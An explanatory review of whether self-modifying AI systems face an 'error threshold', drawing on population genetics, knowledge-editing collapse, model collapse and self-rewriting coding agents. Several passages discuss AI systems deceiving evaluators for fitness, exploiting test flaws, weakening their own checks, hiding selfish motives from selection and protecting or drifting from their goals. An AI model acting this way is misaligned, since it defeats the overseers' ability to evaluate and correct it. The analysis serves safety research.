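Selection does not guarantee improvement in this model. If each program designs only one possible successor, there is nothing to select between, and fitness can decline to zero.

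Fitness can also decline when there are many alternatives. Harris uses the Price equation, which splits the change in mean fitness into two parts. Selection adds the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, which is never negative. Reproduction adds how much fitter offspring are, on average, than their selected parents, which can be negative. If half of the programs have a fitness of 0.8 and half have 1.2, selection raises the mean by 0.04. But if successors are on average 0.05 less fit than the parents that designed them, mean fitness falls by 0.01.

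Harris first considers a weak safeguard, where at least a fraction η of each program's successors are no worse than the program itself. A program could achieve this by proposing a copy of itself some of the time. If f* is the upper limit of the fitness that descendants of the original program can reach, the population's long-run growth factor is then at least

η × f*

This has the same form as σQ in Eigen's derivation. It is also a weak guarantee, since with η = 0.1 and f* = 10 the floor is only 1. Mean fitness need not converge either, and Harris gives an example in which it alternates between two values forever. A copy preserves its parent's fitness for one generation, but may then design something worse.

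### Locked copies

The stronger safeguard is a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and can only produce more locked copies. Harris proves that mean fitness converges to f* if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance η of producing a locked copy. This minimum chance can be very small, but it must be above zero and the same for all programs.

We can follow the proof with f* = 10, η = 0.1 and a target slightly below f*, such as 9.5. We divide the population into two groups, locked programs with a fitness above 9.5 and all other programs.

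The process can reach some program with a fitness above 9.5, say 9.6. Once that program leaves a locked copy, the copy's line grows by a factor of 9.6 every generation, because none of its offspring are worse.

The rest of the population can't grow by more than a factor of 9.5 per generation. Programs with a fitness of 9.5 or less can't exceed this. An unlocked program with a higher fitness, at most 10, sends at least a tenth of its offspring into the locked group, so it adds at most 9 offspring to the rest. No locked program returns to the rest. The locked group therefore grows faster and approaches 100% of the population. The same argument works for any target between 9 and 10, so mean fitness must approach 10.

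The error threshold disappears here for the same reason as in algorithms that keep the best solution. A locked program copies itself perfectly, so preserving its quality no longer depends on successors that may be worse. The other programs can propose designs that are bold or bad without destroying what the locked line has preserved.

The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. In the example, if the locked line with a fitness of 9.6 began as a millionth of the population, these growth rates would guarantee it half the population only after about 1,300 generations. The theorem also concerns only the best fitness that the original program's descendants can reach, which may be far below that of the best possible program.

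Harris also proves that locked programs eventually take over almost the whole population, so nearly all the computing power goes to programs that no longer change. The search can continue in the remaining share because the model, like Eigen's, allows arbitrarily small amounts of a program. With a finite number of programs, the last unlocked one could disappear and end the search. To prevent this, a developer would have to reserve some computing power for new designs.

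### Where the guarantee fails

Locking does not guarantee that most programs are good if fitness has no upper limit. Harris describes a line of programs whose fitness rises so fast that each new one outweighs all the locked copies before it. If 10% of each program's offspring are locked copies, 10% continue the line, and 80% have zero fitness, then nearly 80% of the population can have zero fitness in every later generation. Mean fitness still grows without limit, because a minority of programs have enormous fitness. It is an open question whether mean fitness can repeatedly return to low values in other cases with unbounded fitness.

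High mean fitness may also offer little protection if a single program can cause a catastrophe. Harris separates fitness from utility, a program's value to people. If the expected utility at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly, average utility converges to the expected utility at f*. But if the possible harm has no limit, even a tiny share of bad programs can make expected utility infinitely negative. Locking makes bad programs rare in the long run but doesn't stop them from running, and restoring an old version doesn't undo what its successor did.

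The model also leaves out communication and strategic behaviour between AI systems, and their responses to the people who evaluate them. It doesn't allow developers to merge code from different lines, so it can't show whether recombination would help preserve good designs.

The third danger is a score that rewards deception. Suppose that fitness is the sum of up to 8 points for real usefulness and up to 2 for misleading the evaluator, and that programs can approach both maximums together. Under locking, mean fitness converges to 10, which requires both parts to reach their maximums, so locking preserves deceptive programs as well as useful ones.

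If programs can't maximise both usefulness and deception, the outcome depends on how much less useful the deceptive programs are. A program with 7 points for usefulness and 2 for deception would beat an honest program with 8 for usefulness, but a program with 5 and 2 would lose to the honest one. Harris suggests using objective, automated tests to allocate computing power, which would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators. Programs could still gain fitness by exploiting flaws in the tests.

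## What repeated modification does to AI systems

Researchers have tested how AI systems cope with repeated modification by editing facts in their weights, training them on their own output and letting them rewrite their own code. People chose the changes in the editing and training experiments, so those experiments measure how much change a system can tolerate, not how well it would choose its own changes.

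### Editing facts in a model's weights

Some of the facts a language model stores in its weights go out of date. Knowledge editing corrects one fact by adjusting a few layers, without retraining the rest of the model. Many methods treat a layer as a memory that links keys to values. A key represents the subject of a fact, and its value leads the model to the answer. An edit alters the layer so that the key leads to the new answer, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

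Researchers can count these edits, which makes them close to a mutation experiment on a language model. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited facts one at a time in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They used ROME, which changes one layer, and MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several. With ROME, the model's general language abilities declined slowly until a single edit, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th, destroyed them. With MEMIT, the model gradually forgot earlier edits and then, after about 1,400 edits, abruptly lost many of them.

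A single fatal edit caused ROME's sudden collapse, though the collapse looked like an error threshold. Gupta and colleagues found that the fatal edit also ruined a fresh copy of the model, and that such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. More edits were dangerous mainly because each one might be fatal. If one edit in 500 were fatal, a model would have an 82% chance of surviving 100 edits and a 14% chance of surviving 1,000, even if no damage accumulated. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the fatal edits to the method's original code. A corrected version made 5,000 edits to GPT-J without destroying its general abilities.

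The edit that triggered MEMIT's collapse, by contrast, did no such harm to a fresh copy of the model, so the damage must have built up over the earlier edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks this process in a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights over 20 rounds of 100 edits. The model's general ability held steady for about 1,000 edits, then fell quickly, and almost none was left after 2,000.

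To explain the delay, Zhang and colleagues split each weight matrix into independent directions, each of which turns one input pattern into one output pattern with a certain strength. The strongest directions, which made up 5% of the total strength, could alone recover about 63% of the model's original performance. Random changes of a fixed size did severe harm when they affected the strongest directions and very little when they affected the weakest. MEMIT's edits slowly rotated the strongest directions until, by the last round, they were nearly at right angles to where they started. Removing the part of each edit that touched these directions kept MEMIT stable for 10,000 edits, and Zhang and colleagues tested their approach up to 20,000.

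Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, examined the model's internal activity rather than its weights. They argue that edits instead do harm in the weakest directions, where even a small change is large compared with the normal signal. This distortion was associated with worse performance for ROME and MEMIT, but they found no significant relationship for a newer method, AlphaEdit. Zhang and colleagues have stronger evidence because they deliberately changed the directions and measured the result. Both accounts could still be partly right, because one concerns changes to weights and the other changes to activity.

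### How newer methods raised the limit

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain much of the progress by how far the weights can move from where they started. They compared three ways of making t edits in sequence:

| What each edit takes into account | Upper limit on the growth of the weights | When performance declined |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's original knowledge | Proportional to t | Within a few hundred edits |
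| Original knowledge and the keys of earlier edits | Proportional to 1 + ln t | After thousands of edits |
| The original weights and all edits so far, solved together | Constant | Slightly, over 10,000 edits |

If each edit ignores the earlier ones, every edit can move the weights by the same distance. If a method also protects earlier edits, it has more to preserve each time, so each new edit can move the weights less. The largest possible steps shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum after t edits grows roughly as ln t. A third approach produces the same weights as making all the edits to the original model at once. These limits assume that individual edits do not grow in size, which stops being true when a model is close to collapse.

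With the third approach, the model Qwen3-8B scored 72.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000. The success rate of the edits fell from 98.8% to 91.3%. On the same set of facts, the locality score, which is meant to measure whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same, was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000.

Liu and colleagues' approach keeps the original weights and calculates every edit from them. It somewhat resembles the algorithms that keep the best version, except that it preserves the starting point instead. For a self-modifying system, the number of modifications may matter less than whether each one builds on the previous version or on a trusted original.

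Other methods limit the damage by controlling step size. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) restricted how much the weights grew and stopped each edit before it overfitted the new fact. They made 10,000 edits without losing performance on other tasks.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied methods that rescale each edit using statistics from all the edits so far. With this rescaling, early edits made later ones more successful because they improved the statistics. General language ability in Llama 3 stayed roughly stable over 30,000 edits. Without it, the edits did not work, and one model gave the intended answers 39.13% of the time after 20,000 edits, compared with 39.14% before any.

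*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest number of edits, two million. In Llama 3, the success rate was 85.7% after 20,000 edits and 83.5% after two million. General ability was tested only up to 20,000 edits, so the result at two million shows that the model kept accepting new facts, but not whether it kept its other abilities. Each update combined 100 edits, so two million edits amounted to 20,000 successive changes to the weights.

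No single number of edits is safe for every model. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested five combinations of model and editing method over 1,000 edits. Three fell to random guessing on MMLU. The editing method MEMIT nearly preserved Qwen2.5-7B's score but destroyed Mistral-7B, a model of similar size. The edits kept succeeding in all of these runs, so a developer who checked only the edited facts would not have noticed the damage.

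A developer can also avoid the problem by storing new facts as text instead of changing the weights. Ren and colleagues compared editing with a method that gives the model the relevant stored facts with each question. On a reasoning model, this method averaged 60 across four measures, against 24 for AlphaEdit, the best method that changed the weights. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025) also found a large advantage for stored text. Stored text makes answers slower, but a developer can undo a bad entry by deleting it, which is much harder with thousands of overlapping changes to the same weights.

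### Training on a model's own output

Developers increasingly train models on text that earlier models wrote. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that repeating this over several generations can cause model collapse, in which the models lose information about the original data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how rare events and unusual wording disappear first, and the models eventually produce repetitive text.

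The simplest version of this process is the same as genetic drift, with n examples from the previous model in place of n parents. If an expression makes up one in 1,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that the next 1,000 examples will not contain it. A model that only reproduces what it has seen can then never recover it. The loss is irreversible, as in Muller's ratchet, but here no selection opposes it. The chance that two random examples differ falls by a fraction 1/n in each generation.

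Real language models can produce sentences they have never seen, so drift is only part of the explanation. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists two other causes: a model may be too simple to represent the data, or its training method may introduce a bias.

Drift reduces diversity from the first generation, so there is no threshold number of generations before the loss begins. Theories disagree about how fast the damage grows. The loss of diversity through drift is at first proportional to the number of generations. For normally distributed data, however, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a minimum amount of damage that at first grows with the square of that number.

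A threshold can appear in the mixture of training data. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model of language to show that collapse is unavoidable when a model trains only on synthetic data, meaning data that other models produced. They also estimated the amount of synthetic data below which a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data can avoid collapse.

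A small share of real data may be enough, and population genetics offers a way to see why. Let a fraction m of the n examples in every generation be new and real, and trace two examples back through the generations that produced them. At each step, the chance that they came from the same earlier example is about 1/n, and the chance that at least one of them is real is about 2m. The chance that they turn out to be copies of one example before either line reaches real data is therefore

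1 / (1 + 2nm)

With 10,000 examples and 1% real data, this is 0.5%, but with no real data it eventually reaches 100%. Biologists use the same formula for a small population that receives a few migrants in each generation. The Deterministic Horizon also finds that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

The early experiments on model collapse replaced all the old data in every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) instead trained each model on the original data and everything that earlier models had produced, and collapse no longer occurred.

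A simple calculation shows how accumulation helps. Suppose each generation only has to estimate an average, and its random sampling error has variance v. If each generation replaces the data, the errors add up and the variance after T generations is Tv. If the data accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its error moves the estimate by only 1/i as much. The variance is then

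v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²)

which never exceeds 1.65v. After 100 generations it is 1.63v, compared with 100v under replacement. As in the better editing methods, each new change has less influence because the system keeps a record of what came before.

Some researchers dispute that accumulation solves the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and a result that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress.

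Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. In the calculation above, the error stops growing, but the model may still not improve. If the synthetic data contain a consistent bias, adding more of them does not average it out. A stable error may therefore satisfy a developer who wants to preserve a model's abilities, but not one who wants each generation to be better.

Another remedy is to check synthetic data with a verifier before using them. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight-line relationship to data. Whether checking improves the next model depends on how much synthetic data that model uses and on how selective and biased the verifier is. A biased verifier would presumably push successive models towards its own mistakes, even as it removed random errors.

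Developers can also direct the new data at known weaknesses. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) presents a method that identifies which problems a model gets wrong and generates examples for the skills it lacks. The method also adds some noise so that the examples do not all resemble the model's most likely output. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than drawing on many.

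### Agents that rewrite their own code

A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a practical version that uses tests instead of proof. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for editing software. In each round, the system selects agents from an archive, and they modify their own code to produce new agents. It then tests the new agents, adds the working ones to the archive and discards the rest.

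On a benchmark of real software problems, the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50%. Its lineage included two temporary drops in score. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected those versions, much as it would prevent an evolutionary algorithm from crossing a fitness valley. But two drops in one lineage are little evidence of how often accepting a lower score matters.

The rising score is also weak evidence of how much modification an agent can tolerate, because the best score in an archive cannot fall, whatever share of the new versions are broken. If nine in ten failed, the best score could follow the same upward path as if none did, but the search would need about ten times as many attempts. To find a threshold, researchers would need to vary the size of the modifications and count how many new agents did worse than their parents.

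A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, takes more account of what an agent's descendants achieve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the machine guides its search with a measure of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. This resembles Harris's lineage exponent, which also counts a program's successors in its favor.

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the archive or the rule for selecting parents. The experiment therefore did not test what would happen if a system could also modify its own checks.

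### Losses outside the target

Self-improvement can damage properties that nobody is trying to change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through experience. Some became less safe as they accumulated memories of earlier tasks, and others introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools. Even agents that used leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had these problems. An agent's memory is part of its scaffolding, so its behaviour can deteriorate without any change to its weights.

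Anand measured a similar loss in edited models, using a skill that standard tests of editing leave out. When a model remembers one answer and a document gives another, it has to decide which to believe. For questions about facts that nobody had edited, Anand compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers:

M = ln P(document's answer) − ln P(remembered answer)

A positive M means that the model favours the document. A model with good judgement should produce very different values of M for reliable and unreliable documents. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with a cautious form of fine-tuning, the model's MMLU score was unchanged at 62.75%. But the spread of M had shrunk by 36% when the document made a false claim, and the error rate in the quarter of decisions where the model was most confident had risen from 22% to 34%.

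The loss also appeared in a more realistic test, where each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59% to 47% after the fine-tuning and to 45% after 1,000 edits with MEMIT. Because every question included conflicting documents, the drop is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use.

The size of the change to the weights does not explain the result, since a random change of the same size had almost no effect on the model's judgement. Even random damage that cut the MMLU score to 37% harmed its judgement less than MEMIT did, although MEMIT left the score at 60.5%. The fine-tuning also made the model much worse at predicting text, but random changes that harmed text prediction almost as much did less harm to its judgement.

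Anand then applied MEMIT's changes to each of the five layers separately. Each layer's changes had almost no effect alone, and the five effects added up to a 3% reduction in spread, but applying all the changes together reduced spread by 38%. Yampolskiy assumes this kind of combined damage in his argument about bugs. Here it came from five parts of one set of edits, each of which a developer would have approved after testing it separately.

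The loss of judgement also depended on the order of the edits. In Mistral-7B, it varied more than threefold across three orderings of the same 1,000 edits. Three runs are too few to establish a typical loss, but the loss in each was more than ten times the largest loss from random changes.

### Release size and failure in ordinary software

Software teams have long experience of modifying systems that must keep working. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys them about how quickly they deliver changes and how often those changes cause problems. *AI Impact Brief* reports that in DORA's 2024 findings, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. The brief attributes the instability mainly to larger changes, because AI made it easy to put more code into each one.

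The effect of batch size follows from the same arithmetic as the error threshold. If each change has a 5% chance of causing a failure, a release with ten independent changes has a 40% chance of containing at least one faulty change. Ten separate releases would contain as many faulty changes on average, but the team could trace each failure to a single change and roll it back without losing the other nine.

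DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reported better results for speed. TechTarget reports that the survey had 5,000 respondents and that DORA's lead described the improvement in outcomes as real but not huge. According to the AI Impact Brief, teams that used more AI now delivered more software, but the stability problem remained. These are correlations, so teams that adopted AI may have differed in other ways.

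The latest figures suggest a modest decline in reliability rather than a collapse. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) describes a DORA model in which the share of changes that cause failures rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI. A team that makes 100 changes a month would go from five failures to six, or to nine if AI also let it make 150 changes.

The same article reports much larger increases in incidents, of 242% per pull request (a proposed change to the code) and nearly 60% per month. If both figures described the same teams, those teams would have cut their pull requests by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with faster delivery. The two figures probably come from different measurements, so the change in the failure rate is easier to interpret.

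An average can also hide large differences between organisations. *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report*, by DX, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, found that failure rates at many organisations had risen or fallen by about three percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. DX concluded that AI had amplified variation that already existed. Over the same period, code had become easier to maintain but engineers had become less confident in their changes, although the two measures usually move together.

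## Does the comparison carry over to self-modifying AI?

Few authors have asked in print whether a self-modifying AI has anything like an error threshold. Yampolskiy writes one paragraph about the build-up of bugs. Harris models AI systems that design their successors but does not look for a critical rate of change. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* derives a threshold, but for programs that mutate at random.

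More has been written on whether natural selection would make AI systems selfish, as the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) with a detailed account of how the evolution of AI differs from that of living things. Much of their account is also relevant to error thresholds, which they do not discuss.

The argument for carrying the biology over is an inference from the results in earlier sections, and it has three premises:

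1. A working AI system depends on structure that has built up over many versions, and many possible changes would damage it.
2. The more changes a system makes to itself, and the larger they are, the more harmful ones it makes.
3. Checks miss some of the harmful changes.

So beyond some rate of modification, the system loses function.

The conclusion also assumes that harm grows faster than benefit as a system changes itself more often. More frequent changes also bring more improvements and repairs. If harm and benefit both grew in proportion to the number of changes, a system that gained from one change a week would also gain from a hundred. In the models of Eigen and Orr, harm grows faster because one harmful mutation can cancel the benefit of every good one in the same genome. The same happens in AI development when developers accept many changes together, or when later changes build on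 a faulty one. It need not happen if developers test each change separately and can remove any of them without disturbing the rest.

### Designed changes

Harris points out that nearly all the programs that would fit in a computer's memory crash or run forever without producing anything. But engineers and models don't modify an AI system by picking programs arbitrarily. There is usually a reason to expect that a change will help.

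Boudry and Friederich consider this the most important difference between the two kinds of evolution. They note that aircraft improved partly through trial and error and partly because engineers understood aerodynamics. Understanding also allows larger changes, such as replacing a whole component with one designed from scratch. In its announcement of a paper on AI systems that evolve, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary adds that such systems could pass on acquired traits and would not have to wait for useful mutations.

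Design can make harmful changes much rarer, but the error threshold doesn't depend on why damage occurs. Damage enters Eigen's condition only through Q, the share of copies that escape it, so a designer who breaks 5% of new versions has the same Q as a random process that does. Deliberate changes can do serious harm. In the knowledge-editing experiments, researchers chose every edit, yet the early methods ruined the models.

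Design helps more when the designer understands the system better. Boudry and Friederich compare today's opaque neural networks to crops and livestock before modern genetics, when breeders could select for traits but knew nothing about the molecules behind them. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a dormant gene switched back on and made some varieties of potato poisonous. Even now, some plant breeders bombard seeds with radiation and select from the random mutants. If AI systems become harder to understand, engineers will rely more on trial and error, and a larger share of their changes will probably do harm.

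Design also changes the pattern of errors. A designer who misunderstands one component may repeat the same mistake in every change that involves it, whereas random mutations are mostly independent. Designers also tend to know the tests. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 faults and the tests can reveal 90 of them. If the designer runs the tests beforehand and fixes those 90, the official test run will catch none of the remaining ten, so the tests' 90% detection rate does not apply to the faults still present.

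A complete redesign is still the largest possible step in Fisher's sense, even though a system built from scratch has no accumulated structure to damage. The new system has to do everything that people relied on the old one to do, including things that nobody wrote down. A redesign can be safe if the designer knows all the requirements, but a requirement that exists only in the old code is easy to lose.

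### No genome length or per-site error rate

Eigen's formula gives a maximum genome length from an error rate per site. Software has no equivalent of either number, because its length is not fixed and a single line of code may matter more than a thousand others.

Computers also copy files far more accurately than cells copy DNA. Boudry and Friederich put the error rate of DNA copying at about one letter in 100,000 before proofreading and repair, and cite an estimate of at most one in ten billion afterwards. A computer's error rate depends on the quality of the equipment and on disturbances such as cosmic rays. Boudry and Friederich consider it unclear whether variation among AI systems would come mainly from such accidents or from deliberate changes. Only the deliberate changes count as self-modification under this reference's definition. A developer can choose the rate of these changes and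 can set it to zero, whereas no organism is known to have a mutation rate of zero.

Eigen's reasoning does carry over in a more general form that doesn't require a length or a per-site rate. Let H be the average number of harmful changes in each new version, and suppose these changes are independent. The limit for algorithms that discard parents then applies to H. A developer who makes four successors to the best version and deletes the old versions can expect to keep that version's quality only if H stays below ln 4, or about 1.4.

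It also predicts much less. Eigen could estimate the maximum length of an early genome from the chemistry of copying, whereas a developer can find H only by counting how often new versions turn out worse than their parents. The count may soon be out of date because people and models keep changing how they make modifications.

A longer genome gains more mutations, but for software the effect of growth depends on how the parts are connected. If 20 new components all rely on one that the system often edits, each edit can break all 20 of them. If the new components don't rely on that component, the system can grow without making those edits more dangerous. Developers therefore have some control over how the risk grows with size.

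Inheritance also differs. Sexually reproducing organisms inherit from two parents, while AI developers borrow from competitors, reuse public code and combine ideas from many earlier systems. Boudry and Friederich compare this to bacteria that pass genes to their neighbours, and argue that natural selection has less influence when lineages mix this much. Borrowing can repair damage, because a developer who has lost a good component may find an intact copy elsewhere. It can also spread a hidden fault to every system that adopts the component.

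### What checks can miss

A Gödel machine, which relies on proof, would in principle make no harmful changes. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement. Proofs about particular changes are still possible and can be very valuable, but they cover only properties that someone has stated precisely, and "works as well as before" is rarely that precise. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's review shows that the self-improving systems built so far rely on tests.

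A test shows what a system does, but usually not why. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) call such evaluation "phenotypic", after the biological term for an organism's observable traits. They argue that it limits the search for rare catastrophic failures, even when people fully control which systems reproduce.

If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without failing, a developer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.03%. At a million uses a day, that allows up to about 300 failures a day. If a single failure could cause a disaster, the tests have not ruled one out. The developer also has to repeat the tests for each new version, unless they can show that the latest changes don't affect the behaviour in question.

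Checks can improve. Boudry and Friederich describe how aviation became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, regulators set standards and investigators learned from accidents. Nuclear power also became safer. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate, partly because it has many uses. Nuclear engineers can work through known failures, such as a loss of coolant that leads to a meltdown, but a general-purpose AI system could fail in ways that nobody has listed, and better checks for known failures do little about these.

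Rollback is a stronger objection to the comparison, because a system that keeps its best version, or a locked copy of it, has no error threshold when the scores used to choose that version are reliable.

Rollback can greatly reduce the harm from a bad modification, but it can't always eliminate it. Someone has to notice the damage first. If a fault is found 30 releases later, restoring the version before it also discards the improvements made since. Removing only the fault may be difficult if later changes depend on it. Restoring a program also doesn't undo what it did while it was running, such as deleting data, adding faulty code to other systems or training a successor.

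### Changes to the machinery that makes and checks changes

As an AI system improves, it may make fewer mistakes when it modifies itself. If so, improvement lowers H, which makes it safe to improve faster. Copying accuracy may have improved in this way early in the history of life.

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann studied how machines might build other machines, and he thought there was a critical size. A machine below that size can build only machines simpler than itself, while a machine above it can build machines at least as complex as itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose that language models may have a similar threshold, which depends on whether a model can form and use an adequate description of its own workings.

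The review finds no evidence that current models have crossed the error threshold. It cites experiments in which self-correction stopped helping after a few rounds, or made answers worse when the model had no outside feedback. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to how often today's far stronger models make mistakes.

Better models also do not necessarily make fewer harmful changes. If a model halves its error rate per change but makes twice as many changes between checks, H stays the same. More capable models may attempt larger changes, which are more likely to go wrong. A developer would need to measure the number of harmful changes per version to know whether a better model had reduced it.

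The opposite danger is that a change damages the checks. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine had a core that built and copied, and he could add a module for some other function. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, in its journal version, explains that a machine with a damaged core cannot reproduce, while a change to the extra module passes to the machine's offspring. A fault in the core therefore disappears with the machine that has it.

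A fault in an AI system's checks would not remove itself in this way. Weaker checks are easier to pass, so a version that has weakened them may be more likely to survive. Such a version is more like a mutator, an organism that has lost some of its ability to repair DNA but still reproduces. However, a mutator suffers from its extra harmful mutations, while a system with broken checks might keep scoring well.

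The obvious protection is to put the checks where the system cannot change them. Harris assumes this protection, since people control fitness in his model. Developers may not always want such a strict separation, because a fixed test becomes less informative as systems improve. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe a 2026 system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve together with the agents. It confines this joint evolution to limited periods to keep the standard of comparison stable.

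### Goals that no check measures

If a self-modifying system's tests measured only how well it completed tasks, its goals could change like any neutral trait, at the rate of modification.

Suppose that one modification in 1,000 alters a system's goals, and that these modifications are as likely to pass the checks as any others. After 1,000 accepted modifications, the chance that the goals are still intact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the checks then become strict enough to reject nine modifications in ten, the system changes more slowly, but one accepted modification in 1,000 still alters its goals. After another 1,000 accepted modifications, the chance that the original goals remain is about 14%. Stricter checks protect the goals only by reducing the number of accepted modifications, unless they measure something that the goals affect.

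Boudry and Friederich make a more hopeful comparison, between AI systems and domesticated animals. Natural selection often favours selfishness, but breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they have bred many to be gentle and obedient. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to keep, and can reject those that seem selfish or deceitful. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and may build AI weapons.

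Their argument applies to traits that the breeder can observe. They agree that a selfish system which understood the selection criteria might hide its motives, but object that this doesn't explain how the system became selfish in the first place. Neutral change could explain that, because a goal that no test measures can shift by accident. But accidental changes could push a system's goals in any direction, so they give no reason to expect selfishness in particular. Many of the resulting systems might be useless without being dangerous.

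A capable system might also protect its goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that it would have a reason to, because its present goals are more likely to be achieved if its future versions share them. Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this in 2016 for agents that always choose the best action.

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found that the guarantee fails for agents only slightly worse than perfect. Their agent can earn up to one unit of value per step, and gives each later step γ times as much weight as the one before. It can therefore gain at most 1/(1 − γ) from any point onwards, or 100 units if γ is 0.99. Each of its choices is within a small amount ε of the best available value, as judged at the time.

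The problem comes from the discounting. A loss that begins t − 1 steps from now counts for only γ^(t−1) as much today, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε today can tolerate a much larger loss later. Up to a constant factor, the worst possible loss after t steps is

ε / γ^(t−1)

until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, this amount doubles about every 69 steps and reaches 100 units after about 920. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong idea of what people want does much better. With an error of 0.01 in its values, the corresponding bound is two units, however long it runs, because the agent has no wish to change those values further.

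These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents would deteriorate so quickly. They assume the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and nobody outside can correct it. Regular correction by people would break the second assumption. Their result still weakens the idea that a system will keep its goals just because it is good at pursuing them.

An AI could lose a goal through neutral change without anyone noticing, or it could accept the loss because it lies far in the future, as Tětek and colleagues' agent does. A developer can address both problems by testing the goals directly. This would put the goals under selection, although changes too small for the tests to detect would not be selected against.

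### How many changes to put in one release

The objections so far suggest that the safe amount of change depends on how often changes do harm, how well checks work and how much harm a missed fault does. In an invented example of how these interact, faults are independent and the developer can make only a limited number of releases, perhaps because people must review each one.

Each release contains k changes, and each change is worth g if the release works. Each change has a probability b of breaking the whole system. The checks catch most broken releases, which the developer discards, but miss a share m of them. Each missed release causes a net loss of C.

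A release works if none of its k changes breaks it, which has a probability of (1 − b)^k. Writing β for −ln(1 − b) turns this into e^(−βk). The expected net gain from a release is then

gk × e^(−βk) − mC × (1 − e^(−βk))

The first term is the value of the changes multiplied by the chance that the release works. The second is the cost of a missed fault multiplied by the chance that one occurs. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best number of changes:

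k = 1/β − mC/g

With b = 0.05, 1/β is 19.5. If the checks miss nothing, the best release contains 19.5 changes, even though only 37% of such releases work. If mC is 10g, which could mean that the checks miss a tenth of broken releases and each missed one costs as much as 100 good changes are worth, the best number falls to 9.5. The table gives the expected net gain per release, in units of g:

| Changes per release | Nothing missed | mC = 10g | mC = 20g |
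|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 3.87 | 1.61 | −0.66 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 1.97 | −2.04 |
| 20 | 7.17 | 0.75 | −5.66 |
| 40 | 5.14 | −3.57 | −12.29 |

When the checks miss nothing, a release that is too large wastes time but does no lasting damage. The expected gain approaches zero as k grows and never becomes negative. With mC at 10g, a release with 24 or more changes does more harm than good on average. This is the closest the example comes to an error threshold, although the gain declines smoothly instead of collapsing suddenly.

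In the last column, every release loses value on average. Once mC exceeds 19.5g, the best number of changes is zero, and a developer who slows down still loses value, but more slowly. Woodcock and Higgs similarly found that fitness fell at every mutation rate they tried when the fraction of favourable mutations was below a critical value.

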